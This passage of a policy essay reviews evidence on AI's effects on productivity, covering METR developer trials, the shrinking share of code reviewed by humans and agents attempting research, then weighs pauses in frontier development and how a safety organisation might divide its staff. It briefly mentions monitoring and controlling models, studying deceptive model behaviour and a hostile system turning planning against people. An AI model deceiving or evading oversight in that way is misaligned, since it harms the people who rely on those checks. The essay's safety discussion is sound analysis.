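The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. Some said the work took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Counting lines of code would also have been misleading, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast time when they used AI.

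Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large, with over a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew them extremely well, which left AI less room to help. An official who has run the same benefit rules for 20 years is in a similar position, but an analyst who has to learn a new subject by Friday may gain a lot.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

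In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable.

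By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for half their tasks, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Her average saving would be 27%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

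Nobody knows how much METR's results understate the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports an overall measured speed-up of 6%, which rises to 20% after adding estimates for the missing tasks and developers. The 20% relies on deliberately generous assumptions, and the author doesn't offer it as a best guess. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

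Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes, and some participants couldn't easily say how long each task had taken them.

### Speed and value

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

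AI can increase speed more than value because it makes unimportant jobs quick enough to be worth doing. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of 20. She has worked 20 times as fast. But if the chart is worth only two hours of her time, she has gained just one hour, because without AI she would never have made it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people answered at least two questions about value with ten times or more. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The British civil servants were also guessing when they estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes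 a day.

### A bottleneck in a policy team

Suppose a ministry spends 100 hours on a policy paper, 30 of them drafting and the rest gathering evidence, consulting other departments and getting approval. AI halves the drafting time, but someone then has to check its draft.

| | Before AI | Drafting twice as fast | With checking included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 30 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
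| Other work | 70 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| Extra checking | 0 hours | 0 hours | 10 hours |
| **Total** | **100 hours** | **85 hours** | **95 hours** |

Doubling the speed of drafting cuts the total by 15%, and the extra checking reduces the net saving to 5%. In general:

net saving = drafting's share of the time × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up) − extra checking as a share of the original time

Even instant drafting would save only 20% here. If the extra checking took more than 15 hours, the ministry would be better off without the tool. Halving that checking to five hours, perhaps by having the software attach a source passage to each claim, would save as much time as tripling the drafting speed instead of doubling it.

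Saving five hours of work may not bring a decision forward. If the committee that approves papers meets once a fortnight, a paper that is ready on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will usually go to the same meeting. And if analysts use the time they save to write more papers, the committee will have less time for each one.

### What happened to checking in one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year, using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and Anthropic released models up to Claude Opus 4.6 during that period. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them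 to the product.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with coworkers as a comparison group to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. An alternative method put the average effect of adoption at about 14%.

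The gain began at about 12% and grew to about double after nine months of use. A four-week trial would have missed most of it. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and could have been zero, which fits METR's finding that AI helped less on old, complicated projects.

The extra work piled up at the review stage. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

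The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not reveal code that works now but is hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in review in openly published AI research software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors it calls "fleet operators". Reviewers had checked only about half of that group's work even before coding agents came into use, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

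A policy team should worry more than a software company about losing human checks, because analysts have no automatic test for whether a briefing has misread a trial. Programmers can test a code change automatically and often learn within minutes if it has failed.

### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the gain through later stages of production. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work alone on a task.

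People who had adopted all the tools recorded 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months did not rise in any. Perhaps many of the extra apps weren't very good, or users hadn't found them yet.

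Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with an estimate of how easily extra AI output can replace human effort at the next stage. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and it rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. If X is the amount of code, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1 and matter equally, the formula for a single stage is:

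output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if people did the same amount of reviewing. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but output would be limited whatever the weights were.

The study was not a randomised trial, and it measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Demirer and colleagues also caution that software is AI's most advanced application, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. A similar bottleneck is still plausible in a ministry, where one minister may have to approve everything.

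Other evidence shows AI writing a lot of code without an equal rise in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Epoch AI found much faster growth among 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of days on which a contributor produced at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had no comparison with engineers working without AI, and does not claim that AI caused the increase.

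### Profits

Profit is one measure of a company's results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive and 50% said it helped them make better decisions. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Over the same year, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

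Bottlenecks or the cost of the tools could explain why profits lag behind personal gains. But people may also be mistaken about their own productivity, as METR's developers were, and few employees can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that affects it. The survey didn't record which models people used. It is useful evidence of what people in business believe, but it can't show whether their decisions improved.

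### Agents that attempt research

If people are the bottleneck, one response is to have agents do whole projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this on two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

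The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every fault in their software. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on such faults. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mainly at judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human graders later found, but mixed serious faults with trivial ones. The agents usually responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, almost all the same faults appeared.

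Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Anonymous conference review might not have been more reliable, since two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers in NeurIPS's own tests. Newer models may do better. On this evidence, the ministry could ask an agent to run an analysis that someone has already designed, but people should still decide which evidence would settle the question.

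The table shows what each study measured. Newer models have overtaken all the named models, so these results are mostly about systems no longer at the frontier.

| Study | AI used | Time | Output | Quality | Decisions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | Graded | No | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Graded | No | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | No | Informally | No | No |
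| METR's second trial | Late-2025 tools | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| He and colleagues | Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Yes | Rough signs only | No | No |
| Demirer and colleagues | Tools from 2022 to 2026 | No | Yes | Indirectly | No | Use of new apps |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Not recorded | Opinion | Opinion | No | Opinion | Opinion on profit |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No | Graded, not blind | No | No |

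The only entry under decisions is people's opinions of their own decisions. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined scored people's decisions, but mostly on set tasks rather than on choices with consequences for an institution.

### Why small trials mislead

A ministry that wants better evidence will have to run its own trial, and a small one could be worse than none. Suppose briefings take ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of six hours because some are much harder than others. The ministry writes 12 with AI and 12 without, and AI saves one hour on each. Chance could plausibly move the measured difference by almost five hours in either direction, so the trial will probably not detect the saving. If it does find a clear saving, the figure will be nearly five times too large, because a smaller one could not have been distinguished from chance.

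To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour saving, the ministry would need about 560 briefings in each group, or about 140 for a two-hour saving. It can reduce these numbers by asking analysts, before they know whether they can use AI, to forecast how long each briefing will take. If the forecasts are as good as those of METR's developers, adjusting for them lowers the number for a two-hour saving from 140 to about 90.

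The same adjustment for task difficulty reduced the slowdown with AI in METR's first result from 34% to 19%. The raw figure was higher partly because random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

### A trial for a policy team

Suppose ten analysts will write 180 briefings over six months. They list each one in advance, with its question, its reader and the hours they expect it to take. An analyst may keep a briefing out of the trial, but must say so and give a reason before the briefings are randomly assigned, so that the ministry knows what kind of work the results leave out. If analysts withhold many briefings, the ministry could run a shorter trial or set everyone the same tasks, two options METR is considering.

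A computer then randomly selects half of each analyst's briefings for AI assistance, so a fast analyst can't make the tool look good by using it more than others do. Every briefing counts in its assigned group, even if the analyst never finishes it or ignores the AI. Otherwise, analysts could drop the hardest briefings from the group without AI.

The analysts time their work instead of estimating the hours at the end of the week. They include the time spent writing prompts and checking sources, and any time colleagues later spend on corrections. If an agent runs while an analyst does something else, she records only the time she spends on the task herself as work, and notes the agent's running time separately.

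Someone removes the names from the briefings and puts them all into the same format. Two specialists then grade each briefing without being told whether the analyst used AI. AI prose can be easy to recognise, so the graders also guess which briefings used AI. If they are right much more than half the time, they weren't really blind, and the ministry should give their marks less weight.

The graders also record errors, and the ministry sets a cost for each kind of error before seeing any results. The table shows what the ministry might find, with staff time valued at £40 an hour.

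| | 90 briefings with AI | 90 briefings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and writing, per briefing | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Checking and correction, per briefing | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Staff cost | £28,800 | £36,000 |
| Minor errors, at £50 each | 45 (£2,250) | 60 (£3,000) |
| Serious errors, at £5,000 each | 4 (£20,000) | 2 (£10,000) |
| **Total cost** | **£51,050** | **£49,000** |

The briefings with AI took 20% less time and contained fewer errors, 49 against 62, but they cost £2,050 more. Two extra serious errors account for all of the added cost. If serious errors were equally likely in both groups, six of them would split four to two or more unevenly about 69% of the time, so the ministry can't conclude that AI causes more of them. It should read all six and look for a cause. For example, if all four serious errors in the AI group came from misread tables of results, it could have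 analysts check every figure taken from a table.

The ministry can find out whether briefings affect decisions by having the responsible official keep a log like the head teacher's, with a first view before each briefing and the final decision after it. The log shows how often briefings change minds in each group, but not whether the changes are for the better. A year later, a panel that doesn't know which briefings used AI can review the important decisions. It should judge each one on what the official could have known at the time, and only then look at the outcome. Where officials stated probabilities, the ministry can also score those probabilities as forecasts.

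Such a review will rarely give a reliable estimate of AI's average effect. If officials in each group changed their minds ten times, and eight of those changes turned out well with AI and six without it, chance could easily explain the difference. But the review is still worth doing, because decisions can matter far more than staff time. The AI group saved £7,200 of staff time in six months. A single briefing that stopped the ministry from signing a useless £500,000 contract would save about 70 times as much.

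A trial that assigns AI by task also can't show what happens when everyone uses AI for everything. Only half the briefings in this one involve AI, so senior officials may never receive more than they can read. The ministry could then introduce the tool to one team at a time, in random order, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. This comparison should run for at least nine months, because the software company's gains took that long to build up, and it should track how many briefings each senior official reads closely enough to comment on.

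## Dividing effort between present tools and the dangers of future systems

The education ministry only has to find out whether its analysts work better with AI than without it. An organisation working to reduce the dangers of future AI has a harder choice, because its staff could spend the hours they give to present tools working on those dangers directly.

### Two complaints about distraction

One complaint from supporters of present-day tools is that people who fear future systems neglect safe ones they could use now. A model that sorts consultation responses on a ministry's own server doesn't become riskier because a company elsewhere is training a stronger one. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone can still use an older model to summarise tutoring studies. This argument is a good answer to people who refuse to use any AI, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much time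 to spend on the tools.

The other complaint is that developers use the hope of future benefits, such as cures for cancer, to justify building risky systems while people make little use of the ones they have. Only benefits that existing systems can't provide should count in favour of a new one. If a new system would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, but fuller use of existing AI would prevent 60,000 of them, only the other 40,000 would be a reason to take the extra risk.

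Waiting also means that some people will die who could have been saved. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) accepts that cures would take longer, but argues that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do so safely, and that almost everyone will still benefit. A disaster, by contrast, might be permanent. But those who die in the meantime won't benefit, so someone who is old or seriously ill may reasonably accept more risk to get cures sooner.

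### What a pause could leave in place

Some advocates think a pause could speed up other technologies for a while. They would stop only work that makes AI better at improving AI, such as automated AI research and chip design. Scientists could keep using AI to study proteins or prove theorems.

The argument depends on the fact that models improve mainly at the tasks for which developers collect data and build training exercises. Leading companies now spend heavily on exercises in AI research, and a pause might move that money to medicine or materials science. On one estimate, spending a frontier model's whole budget on biology could improve a model's abilities in that subject by a factor of 10 to 100. Companies would also have less reason to cheat on the pause, because they could keep selling their other products.

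No experiment supports the factor of 10 to 100, and investors funding a race to superhuman AI might not put as much money into biology. Advocates also accept that other sciences would eventually progress more slowly than with the more capable models.

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would use legal limits on computing power to prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would build "Tool AI" instead. He defines AGI as AI with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable, but none has all three properties. Under his proposal, developers of more autonomous tools would have to state how likely the system is to exceed its limits, and justify the figure.

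Anthony Aguirre proposes many of the same uses as the Forethought sketches, such as tracing claims to their sources and mediating disputes between large groups. *Keep The Future Human* argues that current AI can already do this work but that markets won't supply the tools. His later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, again argues for purpose-built tools under human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre* lists legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation among his proposals.

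### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, many people at AI companies came to support some kind of slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

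More specific proposals followed in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he didn't say where to set the first one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also asked Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

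None of these proposals would stop a ministry from using a model it already has. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants in a 2023 debate on pausing AI broadly agreed that a successful pause would still allow smaller models. So an organisation can support a slowdown and use present tools without contradicting itself.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of whether a pause frees people for other work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The delay freed skilled people, but the company used them to make its own models safer rather than to work on medicine or decision tools. Six weeks is too short to show what companies would do in a long pause.

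### Are present systems good enough?

The strongest claim for existing AI comes from the economist Michael Webb, whom Aguirre quotes. Webb thought that models of GPT-4's size, refined further but not made bigger, could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth. This is an opinion, and nobody can test it while companies keep releasing stronger models.

For narrower tasks, the answer varies. GPT-4o was good enough to sort consultation responses when officials checked its work. In forecasting, a freeze in early 2025 might have sacrificed a lot of accuracy, because the best bots nearly caught up with professional forecasters over the following year, though better scaffolds may explain part of the improvement. Training on past results made GPT-4.1 much better at choosing between AI research ideas but hardly helped GPT-3.5.

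A stronger model may also add little where people are the bottleneck, such as when they must review and release software. This supports the complaint that people have not made full use of the AI they have.

AI safety research may be an exception. Researchers who study how advanced models go wrong need advanced models to experiment on, so some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to pause AI development only just before it became dangerous. Todd adds in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that if aligning AI proves too hard for people, AI labour may be the only way to do it in time. If he is right, present systems could be good enough for work in a ministry but not for alignment, the problem that most worries him.

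### Separating safe uses from AI research

A pause that allows most uses of AI needs a rule for distinguishing permitted uses from banned ones. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre fairly easily, but it is much harder to monitor which data and exercises go into each training run, or to decide whether a machine-learning exercise is meant to improve a model's ability in biology. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. Companies might also exploit loopholes, for example by training a model small enough to escape the rule and then using it more efficiently.

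Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day limit on how it uses any newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Someone must still decide which tasks count as such research. For example, if an engineer asks the model to fix a fault in software that stores experimental results, the repair may help safety and capabilities researchers equally.

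Several of the tools in this field could also speed up AI development. The system that learned to choose between AI research ideas could help a funder set priorities, but it could also help an AI company decide which method to try next. Work outside AI research can carry risks too. Advocates of a narrow pause usually count mathematics as safe, but Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards.

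At the DealBook panel that month, Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the 2022 paper that listed poor epistemics among AI safety problems, called for a pause in frontier training. Another panellist, Max Hodak, objected that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). That seems exaggerated for a limit on the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of specialised chips. The objection is more serious for rules about what people may do with a model once they have it. International enforcement would be harder still, and one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

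### The case for working on something else

Few people work on the dangers of advanced AI. Todd estimates that thousands work full-time on the measures he recommends, compared with more than 100,000 working to bring advanced AI about sooner. He lists 11 priorities, including research on controlling AI, security at AI companies and protection against engineered pandemics. Tools for decision-makers are only part of one priority, so someone who builds a negotiation aid is not available to work on most of the others.

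Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that this work can direct much more AI labour towards the same problems. They also think more people can contribute at once, whereas people trying to influence politics often compete for access to the same few decisions. Their argument is plausible if the tools work and people adopt them.

Another reason to work on something else is that companies may build the tools anyway. 80,000 Hours reply that if everyone waits for the market, good decision tools may arrive only after AGI, when they could be too late to help avoid a catastrophe.

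#### Political will

Better advice achieves little if nobody in power wants to act on it. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that governments and companies haven't taken many useful measures they already know about. For example, he says no government requires synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

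He expects AI to become excellent at forecasting but doubts that this will persuade politicians, who have ignored human forecasters with good records. "We can automate the research, but not the consensus," he writes. He also tells readers to discount his argument because his organisation does advocacy. His claim about consensus is probably too strong, since the Habermas Machine increased agreement in small groups. But those participants had no voters or party leaders to answer to, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI could help governments agree.

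His research shows how advocates can use present tools. He searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI for exact words and found only one that mentioned "takeover". A reader then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every submission and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or similar concerns in different words. He had another Claude model reread 64 submissions, found about nine that described a danger to humanity's existence, and added the 7% figure to his essay. An advocate who relied on the word search would have missed most of the possible allies.

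Political will can also change faster than a research programme can. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern had made safety legislation more likely. If Congress takes up such a law, staff who can check a draft quickly will become more useful.

#### Speeding up dangerous AI

The most serious worry is that decision tools could do harm even when they work. A successful product may attract money and talent to AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare. A better forecasting system might also improve AI planning, which a hostile system could use against people.

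Forethought think that a tool's effect on when more capable AI arrives depends on the kind of tool. A negotiation aid is peripheral to AI progress, so it could speed progress up only by adding to the excitement that attracts investment, and slow it down only by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the overall effect to be very small. Other tools, such as one that automates a kind of research, could speed up AI more directly. For these tools, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

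For a rough calculation from Todd's figures, suppose 100,000 people are speeding up AI and 3,000 are working on its dangers. A ten-person team spends two years, or 500 working days each, on a decision tool, and all of its work speeds up AI as much as the average developer's does. The team adds 0.01% to the total effort and brings advanced AI forward by 0.05 working days. The 3,000 people working on AI's dangers lose a combined 150 days of preparation, which is 3% of the 5,000 days the team spent on the tool.

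At that rate the acceleration does little harm. But if the team discovered a method that every AI company copied, and so had 100 times the average developer's influence, the loss would be 15,000 days, three times the team's own work. Teams should therefore worry more about publishing a general technique than about adding slightly to the excitement. 80,000 Hours similarly recommend lower-risk tools, such as fact-checkers, over tools for strategic planning or persuasion, but add that a tool that slightly speeds up dangerous AI could still be worth building if it greatly improved important decisions.

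### Thirty per cent or a few hundred people?

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended that around 30% of people working on existential risk focus on AI tools immediately. They thought the share could easily rise above half once the tools became important. 80,000 Hours suggests that a few hundred particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people work on them. The gap between these recommendations depends on the size of the field, which Todd describes only as "in the thousands".

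| People in the field | 30% | Half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

In a field of 1,000, both recommendations could mean about 300 people. With 3,000, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would want about three times as many.

They also count more kinds of work. Their 30% includes people who automate AI safety research, improve computer security or build systems to detect new pathogens, and people who prepare their current jobs for automation. The 80,000 Hours profile covers only tools for knowledge and coordination, and leaves the other work to its profiles on specific dangers. If 600 of the 900 people in the middle row worked on safety research, computer security or pathogen detection, the remaining 300 would match the smaller recommendation.

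The rest of the difference comes from judgements about how quickly the field can grow. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people could pursue many projects in parallel and would benefit from starting early. 80,000 Hours sees few existing jobs, so newcomers would often have to found their own projects, and it expects some projects to have little effect or do harm. It would prefer a small group to test the work first and prepare the way for others.

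Neither recommendation is based on a calculation. The caution of 80,000 Hours seems better justified for new tools, because hardly any studies have shown that a tool improved an institution's decisions. That lack of evidence is a weaker reason against trying existing tools in existing work, since an organisation can do so cheaply and stop at any time.

### An allocation for ten people

Suppose a safety organisation has ten staff who study deceptive behaviour in AI models and advise legislators. It should budget separately for using AI in its own work and for building tools for others, because one can succeed while the other fails.

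For the organisation's own work, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise choosing tasks that recur often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current AI. Sorting thousands of model transcripts by type of behaviour would qualify, but choosing next year's research programme would not. They also suggest using standard templates and saving examples of good work, both of which would also help a later model. The organisation has one person spend half their time on this.

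A second staff member spends six months on a tool for others, perhaps one that checks the sources in briefings for legislators. This should be someone who wants to run a new project and whose current work a colleague can cover. The table shows the trial and three ways the organisation might divide its staff afterwards.

| Full-time staff | Six-month trial | Only use in its own work pays off | Both pay off | Neither pays off |
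|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety and policy work | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Using AI in that work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Building a tool for others | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

During the trial, the 8.5 people doing existing work must get about 6% more done to make up for the missing half-position. The organisation can't measure a gain that small by itself. If its tasks vary as much as the ministry's briefings, it would need about 1,600 tasks with AI and 1,600 without to detect it. It could pool results with similar organisations, or keep only the uses with an obvious benefit after checking, such as sorting transcripts in a day instead of a fortnight.

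The outside tool has to be worth as much as the work its builder gave up. If a year's work is 1,600 hours, 40 users would each have to save about 40 hours a year, or just under an hour a week, on work of similar value. Better decisions could justify the tool with fewer users, but the organisation would need examples, such as a false claim that the tool caught before a vote. If the tool meets this standard, the organisation could move to the split under "Both pay off", which assigns 30% of its staff to AI tools. It should close the project if few people come back to the tool, if a company releases something as good, or if the keenest users turn out to be AI developers who want to speed up their research.

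Outside events could also change the split. If legislators began drafting a law on frontier training, the builder might do more good by spending three months briefing them. If an AI company offered a large amount of computing power for automated safety research, the organisation might immediately move several researchers to that work, provided it had already saved the examples and tests they would need.
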